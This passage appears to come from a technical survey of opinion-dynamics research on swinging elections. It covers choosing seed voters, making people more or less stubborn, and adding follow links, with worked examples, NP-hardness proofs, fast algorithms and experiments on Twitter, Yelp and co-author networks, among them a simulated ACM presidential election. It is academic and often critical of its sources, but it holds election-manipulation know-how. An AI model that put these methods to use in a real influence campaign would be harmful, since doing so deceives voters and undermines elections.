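Raising voter j's private opinion to 1 therefore adds ρ_j(1 − s_j) to the total, regardless of who else the campaign persuades. The best set is the k voters for whom this gain is largest.

To see the difference, suppose Ana and Ben now both have private opinions of 0 and stubbornness 0.5. Changing Ana's private opinion to 1 moves her expressed opinion to 2/3 and Ben's to 1/3, which adds 1 to the total. Changing Ben's as well adds another 1. If the attacker instead fixes Ana's expressed opinion at 1, Ben's moves to 1/2 and the total rises by 1.5. Fixing Ben's too adds only 0.5, because Ana had already moved him to 1/2. A seed who stops listening changes the shares m_ij for everyone else, so the value of each seed depends on the other seeds.

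If links are equally strong in both directions and everyone gives their private opinion a weight of 1, as in the version by Gionis and colleagues, the answer is simpler still. Their averaging formula can be rearranged as

x_i − s_i = sum over friends j of w_ij (x_j − x_i).

In the sum of these equations over everyone, each link appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out. Total expressed opinion therefore equals total private opinion in any network, and adding or removing links cannot change the average. Every ρ_j is 1, so the campaign should win over the k people who like the target least.

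The same choice works badly when the attacker fixes expressed opinions. Gionis and colleagues tested an imaginary campaign to promote data mining on a network of 635,585 computer scientists. Choosing the people with the lowest private opinions did very poorly, while choosing those with the most co-authors did much better. An attacker therefore has to know whether persuasion changes what people think or only what they say, and for how long.

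A person who never adapts has far more influence than one who does. In a network with symmetric links, a newcomer with a private opinion of 1 who adapts like everyone else raises the sum of everyone's opinions by exactly 1, even if millions of people are listening. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single media source that never adapts is much more powerful than one that does. Much of the power of seeds in these models therefore comes from the assumption that they keep their opinions fixed until polling day.

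Wang and colleagues also made the exact calculation practical. Solving the equations directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people, and did not finish within six hours on the smallest of their eight networks, which had 317,080 people. Their faster algorithm calculates upper and lower limits for each person's contribution and refines them only for people who might still belong in the top k. With k = 64, it took 157 seconds on a network of 58.7 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, and 280 seconds on one of 41.7 million Twitter users with almost 1.5 billion links. When most people had low stubbornness, both took about half an hour. They generated all opinions and stubbornness values at random, so these tests measure the algorithm's speed, not its effect on real users.

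Some related problems do not require looking at every user. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates average opinion from random walks that start from a sample of people, so the running time grows more slowly than the network.

Computing time is thus no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of campaign, but data may be. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026) call it highly unrealistic to assume precise knowledge of people's opinions. They study a planner who can make people more or less stubborn. A planner who knew all private opinions exactly would do best to give all the influence to the most favourable person. But suppose three people each appear to have an opinion of 0.9, and an unknown one of them may really be at 0. Relying on one person could then leave the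 average opinion at 0, while sharing influence equally among the three guarantees at least 0.6.

### More approval without more votes

All these methods maximise the target's *cumulative score*, the sum of all voters' opinions of the target. But the candidate with the highest score can still lose when each person votes for their favourite. If three voters rate the target at 1, 0.4 and 0.4 and all rate the only rival at 0.5, the target has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5, but loses by two votes to one.

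Saha and colleagues show in a four-voter example how this can mislead an attacker. Candidate A is the target and B the only rival. Voters 1 and 2 listen to nobody. Voter 3 gives equal weight to voters 1 and 2, voter 4 listens only to voter 3, and voters 3 and 4 both have stubbornness 0.5. The voters start with these opinions:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
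| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

An immediate vote would give A three votes to one. After one round without seeds, voter 3's opinion of A is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.80)/2 = 0.60,

and voter 4's is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75. The same calculation for B gives 0.775 for voter 3 and 0.90 for voter 4. Voter 4 has therefore switched to B, and the vote is tied at two each. The attacker can now add seeds for A at the start, while opinions of B after one round stay at 0.35, 0.75, 0.775 and 0.90. Each column of the table gives the opinions of A after one round, and A's resulting scores, for one choice of seeds.

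| | No seeds | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voters 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's opinion | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Voter 2's opinion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Voter 3's opinion | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Voter 4's opinion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cumulative score | 2.55 | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.15 | 2.80 | 3.55 |
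| Votes for A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Copeland score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one seed, seeding voter 1 raises the total opinion of A the most, from 2.55 to 3.30. A's average is then 0.83 against 0.69 for B, but A gains no votes and the election is still tied. Most of the increase comes from voter 1, who already preferred A. Seeding voter 3 raises the total only to 3.15 but wins A all four votes, because it converts voter 3 and lifts voter 4's opinion of A to 0.95, above the 0.90 for B.

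The example also proves that vote counts are not submodular. Adding voter 2 as the first seed wins no votes, but adding voter 2 after voter 1 wins one. The Copeland score is not submodular either, because voter 2 adds nothing to it alone but turns the tie into a win for A when added to voter 1. Voter 3 must move by more than 0.175 to prefer A. Seeding voter 1 moves voter 3 by 0.15 and seeding voter 2 moves voter 3 by 0.05, so only both together are enough. The cumulative score has no such threshold, and voter 2 adds 0.25 to it whether or not voter 1 is a seed.

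Diminishing returns therefore do not hold here even with only two candidates, and they also fail in cascades where some voters need two articles to change their minds. The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee applies to the cumulative score but not to votes, so maximising votes requires other algorithms.

The best seed also depends on when the vote takes place. If it takes place one round later, voter 3's improved opinion of A has time to influence voter 4. With voter 1 as the only seed, voter 4's opinion of A becomes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825, while their opinion of B falls to 0.7875. A now wins by three votes to one, whereas the same seed left the election tied after one round.

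Saha and colleagues found the same gap between approval and votes on large networks. Seeds chosen to maximise total opinion did poorly on both plurality and Copeland scores.

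## Algorithms that choose seeds to win votes among several candidates

An attacker who needs votes rather than approval must maximise votes directly. In the task that Saha and colleagues define, the attacker knows everyone's original opinions and stubbornness and the weight of every link. Given a target candidate, a number of seeds k, a time horizon t and a voting score, the attacker looks for the k seeds that give the target the highest score after t rounds. Opinions spread by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, and each seed's opinion of the target stays at 1 throughout.

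Rivals may also have seeds, provided the attacker knows those seeds before the first round. The algorithm then computes the final opinions about the rivals once and treats them as fixed, which it can do because opinions about different candidates spread independently in this model.

Even the best k seeds may not be enough to win, so Saha and colleagues also consider how to find the fewest seeds that make the target win. Adding a seed never reduces the target's votes in this model, so the algorithm can use binary search. It first tries half the electorate as seeds, then a quarter if the target wins or three quarters if not, and so on. For 2.3 million users, this takes about 21 steps. Each step only approximates the best set of seeds, so the algorithm may return more seeds than necessary.

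### Which scores are hard to maximise

| Score | NP-hard to maximise? | Submodular? |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality | Yes | No |
| Approval of the top p | Yes | No |
| Positional scoring of the top p | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Left open by Saha and colleagues | No |

The proof for plurality again uses the problem of covering every link in a network with k people. Nobody is stubborn. Everyone's opinion of the target starts at 0, and their opinion of the only rival is just below 1. After one round, a voter prefers the target only if the voter is a seed or all their contacts are seeds. The target therefore wins every vote only if each link has a seed on at least one end.

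A similar construction resolves the open question about Copeland. It starts with any network with m links and creates one voter for each person and one for each link. Each link voter gives equal weight to the two people at its ends, and the other voters are influenced by nobody. Everyone's opinion starts at 0 for the target and 0.25 for the only rival, and the vote takes place after one round. A link voter prefers the target if at least one of the two people is a seed, because its opinion of the target rises to at least 0.5.

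If k people cover all the links, seeding them wins the votes of all m link voters and the k seeds, m + k in total. Seeds that leave a link uncovered win at most m + k − 1. The reduction then adds voters with fixed preferences so that the target needs exactly m + k of the original votes for a majority. The target can beat the rival only if k people can cover all the links, so maximising the Copeland score is NP-hard.

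With two candidates, the target's Copeland score is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so, as with the probability of victory in cascade models, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best score unless P = NP. The construction also shows that finding the fewest seeds needed to win a two-candidate plurality election is NP-hard.

### Sandwich approximation

When a function is not submodular, researchers can sometimes prove a weaker guarantee by measuring how far it departs from diminishing returns, but for plurality in the four-voter example that guarantee is zero. Saha and colleagues instead use *sandwich approximation*, which places the vote count between two functions that do have diminishing returns. Lu, Chen and Lakshmanan introduced this method in 2015 for other influence-spreading problems.

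The upper bound counts everyone who might vote for the target:

UB(S) is the number of voters who would choose the target without any seeds, or who are at most t links from a seed in S.

Nobody else can vote for the target, because influence travels one link per round. The lower bound looks only at voters who would choose the target anyway:

LB(S) = sum of those voters' opinions of the target after t rounds, with the seeds in S.

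Seeds cannot drive these voters away, so each of them is worth one vote, and their opinion is at most 1.

The algorithm runs the greedy method three times, on the upper bound, the lower bound and the vote count itself, and keeps the seed set that wins the most votes. Maximising the upper bound takes about 2% as long as maximising the vote count, and maximising the lower bound takes about 5%.

The guarantee comes mainly from the upper bound. Let S_U be the seeds that the greedy method picks for it, and S* the seeds that would win the most votes. Because UB is submodular, UB(S_U) is at least 63% of UB(S*), which is at least as large as the number of votes S* would win. Therefore

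votes(S_U) ≥ [votes(S_U) / UB(S_U)] × 0.63 × votes(S*).

The attacker can calculate the ratio in square brackets after choosing the seeds. Saha and colleagues calculated it for plurality on a Twitter network and for Copeland on a network of Yelp reviewers, with 100 to 1,000 seeds. The ratio was at least 0.7 in 90% of the trials, which guarantees 44% of the best possible score, and above 0.8 in about half, which guarantees about 51%. In the worst trial the ratio was 0.46, which guarantees 29%.

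These figures apply to all the target's votes, including those the target would get without seeds, so they guarantee an attacker less than they seem to. Suppose a target would win 40,000 votes without seeds and 60,000 with the best seeds. A 51% guarantee then covers only 30,600 votes, fewer than the target would win without seeds. Wilder and Vorobeychik avoided this problem by measuring only the change in the margin.

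The lower bound adds nothing to the guarantee for plurality. It never exceeds the number of votes the target would win without seeds, so 63% of it is always less than the attacker gets by doing nothing. Greedily choosing seeds to maximise the bound might still work well, but in the four-voter example it selects only voter 1, which wins the target no votes.

In a well-connected network, 20 rounds may be enough for any seed to reach the whole electorate. The upper bound (UB) is then the same for every seed set, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing between them, and the ratio equals the target's share of the vote. Twitter's retweet networks are sparser, with fewer than two links per user, so the choice of seeds can change the bound substantially.

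The Copeland score has only an upper bound, which requires that no voter rates two candidates exactly equally. The bound is the number of voters who could help the target in at least one contest, multiplied by the number of rivals and divided by the size of a bare majority. When every voter could help, the bound is about twice the highest possible score, so the ratio of the score to the bound cannot exceed about one half. If the seeds chosen using the bound win the target no contests, the ratio and the guarantee are both zero, which is consistent with the hardness result.

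### Estimating opinions with backward walks

The direct method tries each possible seed in turn and recalculates everyone's opinions round by round. Its running time grows with the product of the numbers of seeds, rounds, links and users. For 100 seeds and 20 rounds on a network of 2.3 million Twitter users with 3.2 million links, that product is about 10¹⁶. For the cumulative score, the gain from adding a user can only shrink as the seed set grows, so the algorithm can skip anyone whose earlier gain was too small.

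Saha and colleagues' faster methods estimate opinions with random walks like those in the proof by Gionis and colleagues. Each walk runs backwards along the links, from a voter to the people who influence that voter. Unlike the walks in that proof, it also stops after t steps, which makes the method suitable for a vote on a fixed day. Each walk returns the original opinion of the person it ends at, and the average over many walks approaches the voter's opinion after t rounds.

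Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, each have stubbornness 0.5. Their original opinions are 0 and 1, and the vote takes place after two rounds. Half the walks from Ana stop immediately and give 0. A quarter move to Ben and stop there, giving 1. The remaining quarter move to Ben, return to Ana, run out of steps and give 0. The average is 0.25, which is exactly Ana's opinion after two rounds.

Now the attacker makes Ben a seed. He stops listening to Ana, so every walk that reaches him ends there and counts as 1. The quarter of walks that used to return to Ana now count as 1 instead of 0, so her average rises to 0.5.

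When the algorithm adds a seed, it can therefore reuse the old walks by cutting each at the first seed it meets. This gives the right answer because making someone a seed changes only that person's opinion and stubbornness, so the probability of the part of the walk before the seed stays the same. For the cumulative score, one pass through the stored walks also shows how much every possible seed would add. Each walk through a person contributes the difference between 1 and the walk's current result.

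The number of walks depends on what the attacker wants to estimate. To estimate one voter's opinion to within 0.1 with 90% probability, the formula requires 150 walks. For plurality, the algorithm must determine which candidate the voter prefers, so the error has to be smaller than the gap between the voter's opinions of the target and the nearest rival. If that gap is 0.01, the formula requires about 15,000 walks. The voters who are easiest to win over, those who are almost undecided, therefore require the most walks.

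Starting walks from every user is still slow on a large network, so the fastest method starts them from a random sample of users and scales up the result, as an opinion poll does. Saha and colleagues call the sampled walks *sketches*. They prove that, for the cumulative score, a large enough sample gives a guarantee arbitrarily close to the usual 63%, with high probability.

They also derive sample sizes for plurality and Copeland but find them of little practical use, so they enlarge the sample until the estimated score stops changing. The estimate stopped changing at 524,288 starting points for plurality on the Twitter network about masks, and at 32,768 for Copeland on Yelp, about 3% of Yelp's users. The fastest method therefore has no proven guarantee for these two scores at the sample sizes in the experiments.

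### Tests on five networks

Saha and colleagues tested the algorithms on networks built from academic papers, restaurant reviews and tweets from 2020.

| Network | Users | Links | Candidates | Target candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP, co-authors | 63,910 | 2,847,120 | 2 | Joseph Konstan |
| Yelp, reviewers | 966,240 | 8,815,788 | 10 | Chinese restaurants |
| Twitter, US election | 2,246,604 | 4,270,918 | 4 | Democratic Party |
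| Twitter, masks | 2,341,769 | 3,241,153 | 2 | For wearing a mask |
| Twitter, social distancing | 3,244,762 | 4,202,083 | 2 | For social distancing |

Only the Twitter election network represents a political contest with more than two candidates. The ten Yelp "candidates" are types of restaurant, and the other two Twitter networks concern positions for and against a public-health measure.

Each link's weight comes from how often two people wrote papers together, how often one retweeted the other, or how often one visited the same type of restaurant within a month of a friend's visit. On Yelp, a user's original opinion is their average rating of each type of restaurant. On Twitter, it is the sentiment of their tweets, as scored by a program. Most Twitter users had posted only one relevant tweet, which can't be used to estimate how readily they change their minds, so Saha and colleagues gave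 them random stubbornness values.

They compared their methods with six others. Two chose seeds by influence maximisation, under the independent cascade and linear threshold models. Three used measures of a user's position in the network, including the number of links and PageRank. The last was the greedy algorithm of Gionis and colleagues, adapted to a fixed time horizon.

The choice of method mattered more for votes than for total opinion. On one of the Twitter networks, the best simple method, choosing the users with the most links, achieved up to 70% of the random-walk method's result on the cumulative score but only 50% on plurality, where the gap was nearly 100,000 users. These percentages probably refer to the votes the seeds add, since the plurality scores on the mask network are all above a million. Seeds chosen by influence maximisation also won comparatively few votes, because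 they are picked to reach people whether or not those people are close to switching.

Seeds chosen to win votes also did comparatively well at reaching people. On the mask network, seeds chosen for the cumulative score reached more than 80% as many people in the cascade models as seeds chosen for reach. Small changes in the voting rule had little effect on which seeds were chosen. On Yelp, the seeds for plurality and for approval of the top two overlapped by 80%.

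Very few seeds were enough to win a plurality contest on two of the Twitter networks:

| Network | Direct method | Random walks | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| Social distancing | 69 | 71 | 74 |

Seventeen seeds are fewer than one in 100,000 users on the mask network. This figure depends heavily on how close the contest was before the attacker intervened, so it does not apply to elections in general. The faster methods needed a few more seeds, but this matters little to an attacker. Choosing seeds from sketches was about a hundred times faster than the adapted greedy algorithm of Gionis and colleagues, and needed only a few gigabytes of memory on the largest network.

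Each of these experiments uses the same opinion model to choose the seeds and to judge them. They show that the algorithms solve the problem well, given the model and its inputs. The methods from cascade models might do better if people respond to messages the way those models assume.

### The simulated ACM election

A simulation of the 2022 election for president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), between Yannis Ioannidis and Joseph Konstan, used the DBLP network. The simulated voters were 63,910 researchers with at least 50 papers each. After 20 rounds without seeds, 13,990 of them (22%) preferred Konstan. With 100 seeds, 46,433 (73%) did, an average gain of 324 votes per seed.

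The increase was large in every research field that Saha and colleagues examined. A researcher can belong to up to three fields.

| Field | Researchers | For Konstan without seeds | With 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | 5,056 | 22.5% | 80.3% |
| Computer networks | 4,969 | 25.0% | 93.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 4,688 | 7.7% | 71.4% |
| Machine learning | 4,263 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
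| Hardware | 4,113 | 19.0% | 84.8% |
| Algorithms | 2,641 | 5.1% | 52.3% |
| Software | 1,729 | 54.1% | 88.4% |

Seven of the top ten seeds had much of their influence in data management, a field that both candidates share and that overlaps with several others. Only one was among the most influential in software, where Konstan already had a majority.

Three quarters of the researchers who switched were almost equally far from both candidates in the co-author network, more than three links from each. Saha and colleagues describe them as neutral and usually easier to win over. But these distances are based only on who had written papers together, so they don't show what the researchers thought of the candidates.

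The opinions are the weakest part of the simulation. A program compared the text of each researcher's papers with that of each candidate's papers, and the more similar they were, the higher it set the researcher's opinion of that candidate. But people may vote for a candidate because of the candidate's experience, plans for the organisation or personal acquaintance with them. Konstan is known for his work on human-computer interaction, yet he starts the simulation with under 8% of that field. One reason may be that the study's keywords for the field include speech recognition, face recognition and digital filtering.

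The model's stubbornness values also suggest that the contest was much closer than 22% to 78%. Saha and colleagues set each researcher's stubbornness to 1 minus the variance of their opinion from year to year. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so everyone's stubbornness is at least 0.75. Researchers in the network have about 45 co-authors on average. If someone gives one forty-fifth of their attention to a seed, that seed directly raises their opinion of Konstan by at most 0.25/45, or about 0.006. Even if all their co-authors became seeds, the rise would be at most 0.25.

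Seeds could therefore win over half the electorate only if very many researchers had almost identical opinions of the two candidates. This is plausible when the opinions are similarity scores between computer scientists' papers. A difference of 0.01 between two such scores may be just noise, but it decides a whole vote in a plurality count. The simulated landslides for Ioannidis and Konstan may both consist largely of near-ties.

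Near-ties would also make the result easy to undo. If a small push can move tens of thousands of researchers towards one candidate, a similar push could move many of them back. In the simulation, Ioannidis had no seeds and did not respond to Konstan's. The algorithm can account for a rival's seeds if the attacker knows them in advance, but not for a rival who waits to see what the attacker does.

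The seeds would be hard to recruit. The top ten include Yoshua Bengio, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, some of the most cited people in computer science. In the simulation, each seed adopts the highest possible opinion of Konstan and keeps it for 20 rounds, whatever their colleagues think. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they and earlier researchers assume such control over seeds is "easy", and they give every seed the same cost. They also compare the 100 seeds only with no seeds, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the swing came from choosing them well and how much any 100 prominent researchers would have achieved.

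The actual election is only a weak check on the simulation. Ioannidis won, as in the simulation without seeds, but a random guess between the two candidates would have had an even chance of being right. ACM (2022) announced the result without vote totals, so the announcement can't be used to check the simulated 22%. The simulation also included every sufficiently prolific author, whether or not they were an ACM member. Only members could vote in the actual election, according to *Ask the Candidates for ACM President!*, a page on which the two candidates answered questions from the computing community.

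It also assumed that everyone votes. In the 2022 election of a similar organisation, the IEEE Computer Society, turnout was 14.1%, and the winner received 2,808 votes to the runner-up's 1,982. If turnout at ACM was similarly low, most of the people the seeds won over would not have voted. But low turnout also reduces the number of votes needed to change a result. The model leaves out the votes a campaign could gain by persuading existing supporters to take part.

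### How many seeds among the undecided?

Saha and colleagues' algorithms need a map of the whole network. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Percolation Threshold for Competitive Influence in Random Networks*, asked how many seeds a candidate needs when the seeds are placed at random among undecided voters. They found that a candidate with fewer seeds than a certain number, the *percolation threshold*, wins almost none of the undecided voters, while a candidate with more wins almost all of them.

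In their model, each voter has a preference for every candidate, and the preferences add up to 1. Support for one candidate therefore comes at the expense of the others, unlike in the model of Saha and colleagues. Seeds give their own candidate a preference of 1 and never change. From time to time, each undecided voter adds up the influence of everyone else in favour of each candidate k, which gives a number z_k, and updates their preference h_k to

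e^(θ z_k) h_k / (sum over all candidates j of e^(θ z_j) h_j).

The constant θ determines how sharply the voter reacts. A voter equally likely to choose either of two candidates becomes 73% likely to choose the first if θ(z₁ − z₂) is 1.

Influence can be negative. Linked people tend to pull each other closer, while unlinked people push each other away. The strength of this repulsion depends on a number β, which Peng and colleagues call the "social temperature". When β is 0, there is no repulsion.

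The proof of the threshold covers random networks made up of groups, in which links are more common within a group than between groups. It applies when the undecided voters form one group, start without a preference, and their average influence on one another is not negative. The candidate with the strongest initial influence on them then gains support, and the voters who move towards that candidate draw the rest in the same direction. The lead grows until the candidate has won the whole group.

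In one experiment, 1,000 of 2,000 voters firmly support candidate 1 and the rest are undecided. Candidate 2 has no supporters and no seeds. Two people have a link with probability 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.2 otherwise. If candidate 1 converts a share ρ of all voters into seeds within the undecided group, the candidate's initial lead in influence is proportional to

0.1 + 0.8ρ − β(0.25 + 0.5ρ).

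The first two terms are the attraction of existing supporters and new seeds, and the remaining terms are repulsion. Setting the lead to zero gives the threshold.

| β | Threshold as a share of all voters | Seeds needed | Share of the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.167 | 333 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.357 | 714 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 100% |

The simulations matched these values closely. If β is below 0.4, candidate 1 needs no seeds. Above 0.4, having many supporters hurts the candidate, because most undecided voters have no link to them and are repelled. At β = 1, the candidate would have to turn every undecided voter into a seed.

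These numbers are far larger than the 17 seeds on the Twitter network about masks. There, candidate 1 already has half the votes and needs only one more to win, whereas the threshold here is for sweeping the undecided voters. The seeds here are also placed at random in a network where everyone has a similar number of links, so none are especially well connected. Finally, Saha and colleagues' model has no repulsion, and repulsion is the sole cause of the threshold here.

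Peng and colleagues also tested their formula on a network of 1,095 political blogs from the time of the 2004 US presidential election. They treated one political camp as firm supporters of candidate 1 and the other as undecided, although the second camp also had clear views. The predicted thresholds were within about 5–10% of the simulated ones. They ranged from 0.236 of all blogs to 0.536, which was the entire second camp. The test supports the formula's accuracy on an irregular network, but not its account of how voters behave.

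In the model's three-candidate case, attackers compete for undecided voters. Candidates 1 and 2 have 1,000 firm supporters each, candidate 3 has none, and another 1,000 voters are undecided. With β = 0.8, candidates 1 and 2 each need seeds amounting to more than 10.6% of all voters, or about 318 seeds, to have a chance. If both exceed this number, the one with more seeds wins almost all the undecided voters, so in theory a lead of one seed is decisive. If both fall short, the undecided voters go to candidate 3, who has no seeds. Peng and colleagues suggest that candidate 3 can also represent not voting, in which case the undecided voters would abstain if both campaigns fell short.

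## What attackers are assumed to control, know and pay for

A model of an attack has five parts: the attacker's goal, the lever they pull, what they know, what they pay, and what their rivals do. Two of the models covered so far make these assumptions:

| Part | Wilder and Vorobeychik | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A larger margin, or a win | The highest score under a voting rule |
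| Lever | Give k people a message | Fix k people's opinion of the target at 1 |
| Knowledge | Every ranking and link probability | Every opinion, stubbornness value and link weight |
| Cost | The same for every seed | The same for every seed |
| Rivals | None | Seeds that the attacker knows in advance |

Most of these assumptions favour the attacker, and later work has relaxed them, usually one or two at a time.

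Besides seeding, Estrada and colleagues review models in which the attacker pushes people's opinions directly (as advertising does), steers a group of leaders, lies about their own opinion, or alters the network. An attacker who can directly push everyone by any amount can bring the whole population to any opinion, so cost is the only limit. These models usually make the cost grow with the square of the push, which favours small nudges to many people. Pushing ten people by 0.1 each, for example, costs a tenth as much as pushing one person by 1. In seeding, the attacker instead pays a fixed price per person, however far that person has to move.

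### Making people more or less stubborn

*Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) starts from an election in which reliable polls put party X at 50.1% and party Y at 49.9%. The attacker wants Y to win but cannot change anyone's private opinion, only how stubborn k people are. The paper calls these people *stooges*, after the participants Solomon Asch planted in his conformity experiments. The attacker makes stooges who already favour Y fully stubborn, so that they stop drifting towards other people's views, and makes those who favour X fully open, so that they only pass on what their contacts think.

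Suppose Ana's private opinion of Y is 1, while Ben's and Cara's are 0.2. Ben and Cara listen only to Ana, Ana listens equally to both, and everyone has stubbornness 0.5. In equilibrium, Ana is at 0.73 and the other two are at 0.47, so Y loses two votes to one. If the attacker makes Ana fully stubborn, she stays at 1, Ben and Cara rise to 0.6, and Y wins every vote. If the attacker instead makes Ben fully open, Ana and Ben settle at 0.84 and Cara at 0.52, so Y again wins every vote.

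Unlike seeding, choosing stooges cannot win Y any votes if nobody privately leans towards Y, because everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of private opinions.

Each voter in this model has one opinion between 0 and 1 and votes for Y if it is above one half. When the median opinion is above one half, Y gets a majority, because the median voter and everyone with a higher opinion vote for Y. When the median is below one half, the majority votes for X. The attacker can therefore ignore the average and concentrate on moving the median across one half.

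Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the highest median that k stooges can achieve. The proof uses the *set cover* problem, which asks whether k sets from a given collection can together contain every item on a list. Ristache and colleagues create a voter for each item and a voter for each set. An item's voter is fully open and listens to the voters for the sets that contain the item. A set's voter is fully stubborn with a private opinion of 0, but is linked to a supporter whose opinion is 1. Making a set's voter open allows the supporter's opinion to reach the voter for every item in that set. The network also includes enough extra voters with opinion 0 that the median rises above 0 only if the supporters' opinions reach every item's voter. An algorithm that guaranteed any fraction of the best median would therefore determine whether k sets are enough, which is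 NP-hard.

Raising a median from 0 to slightly above 0 is not enough to win an election. The same argument applies to winning if every private opinion of 0 in the construction is changed to exactly one half, because the median then exceeds one half only if k sets cover all the items. A similar construction works for any other fixed share of the voters, such as a two-thirds majority.

The greedy algorithm also has a practical weakness here. Suppose many people with opinion 0 listen only to one fully open person whose private opinion is exactly one half. Making that person stubborn may raise the median a great deal, but it cannot lift her followers above one half, so the stooge wins no votes. Ristache and colleagues therefore also use two methods that adjust everyone's stubbornness gradually. One maximises the *Huber estimator*, a smooth compromise between the median and the average. The other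 maximises a smooth count of the voters above one half that gives the most weight to people near that boundary.

The test networks consisted of users who had posted about the same topic, linked by follows or retweets. Every user started with stubbornness 0.5, and the attacker tried to move the median across 0.5.

| Topic | Users | Median opinion | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 3,902 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
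| Beefban | 1,610 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gunsense | 7,106 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 2,134 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Vaccination | 3,409 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| War in Ukraine | 3,409 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Ristache and colleagues report that a small percentage of users acting as stooges could change the median drastically. The Huber method needed the fewest stooges on most networks. The greedy algorithm sometimes needed more than choosing the best-connected people did.

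The median can change drastically even when few votes change. In the Russia network, at least half the users were at or below 0.05, yet the average was 0.49, so more than 40% of users must already have been above one half. The attacker therefore had to convert fewer than one user in ten. The median then jumped because the network was polarised, with hardly any users in the middle. The first four networks in the table were all close contests of this kind, but the vaccination network was not, because its average was as low as its median.

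For the gradual methods, a budget given as a number of stooges limits the total change in stubbornness, so an attacker may have to reach many more people than that number. Turning someone into a full stooge changes their stubbornness by 0.5, and the gradual methods can divide the same total change among many people. With a budget of ten stooges, they can change a hundred people's stubbornness by 0.05 each.

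### Adding links

*Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) changes whom people follow but nothing about the people themselves. Castiglioni and colleagues had studied adding and removing links in cascade models, whereas this paper uses the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, under which links influence opinions gradually. Users divide their attention equally among the accounts they follow, so a new account also takes attention from the old ones. If someone follows four accounts with an average opinion of 0.3 and starts following a fifth at 0.9, the average she sees rises to 0.42. With stubbornness 0.2, the value in the main experiments, her own opinion rises by about 0.1.

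Finding the fewest links that move the median past a given threshold is NP-hard, even if all private opinions are 0 or 1 and everyone is equally stubborn. Biondi and colleagues therefore use approximate methods. Two of these methods select users whose opinions are close to one half and connect them to accounts much more favourable than those they already follow. Others adapt the Huber method and the smooth count to links, or prioritise sources that are both supportive and well connected.

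On three networks with opinions estimated from real data, the best methods reversed the majority:

| Network | Users | Existing links | Links added, as a share of existing links | Links added per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 553 | 17,938 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 1,224 | 19,184 | about 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 548 | 7,276 | 27% | 3.6 |

Only the platform, or someone who controls its recommendations, could add links on this scale. Biondi and colleagues also assume that users accept every suggested link. If users accepted only one suggestion in ten, the platform would need to make about ten times as many, and it could not choose which users accepted.

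On Polblogs, none of the methods that changed people's stubbornness reached the target. Biondi and colleagues think this is because blogs mostly link to others in their own political camp. A more stubborn blogger therefore mainly influences people who already agree, whereas a new link can connect the two camps. But all the methods are approximate, so some set of stooges might still have worked.

Links help only if they lead to suitable supporters. In tests on the Karate Club, a small friendship network where a fifth of the members supported the target outcome, several methods succeeded when the supporters were the best-connected members, but none did when the supporters were scattered at random. Stubbornness matters for the same reason. In the Twitter network, supporters of the target outcome made up 25.5% of users and tended to be well connected. No method reversed the majority when Biondi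 and colleagues made well-connected users the most easily swayed, but several succeeded with fewer links when those users were the most stubborn.

### Charging more for popular people

If each seed costs the same, a famous researcher is as cheap to recruit as an unknown one. Biondi and colleagues instead charge for a stooge according to the number of followers. Adding a link costs 1, and changing a set S of people costs

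ρ × (sum of the numbers of followers of the people in S),

where ρ is at least 1. At ρ = 2, changing someone with 50 followers costs as much as adding 100 links. The table gives the cheapest successful attack on each network.

| Network | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | Links, 3,837 | Links, 3,837 | Links, 3,837 | Links, 3,837 |
| Reddit | Stooges, 160 | Stooges, 320 | Stooges, 800 | Links, 897 |
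| Twitter | Stooges, 735 | Stooges, 1,470 | Links, 2,183 | Links, 2,183 |

Links become cheaper than stooges at a ρ of about 3 on Twitter and about 5.6 on Reddit. The link costs come from a coarse series of budgets, and using the 11% found in a finer search would lower the cost on Polblogs to about 2,100.

The comparison may favour links, because the methods for choosing stooges ignore these prices. An attacker who paid by the follower would look for people with few followers whose contacts were close to one half. Nobody has measured ρ either, and Biondi and colleagues present the formula only to show how the comparison depends on it. Adding a link may cost a platform almost nothing, while an outsider may be unable to add one however much they pay. None of these models accounts for the risk of discovery.

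### Why a median does not settle a three-way race

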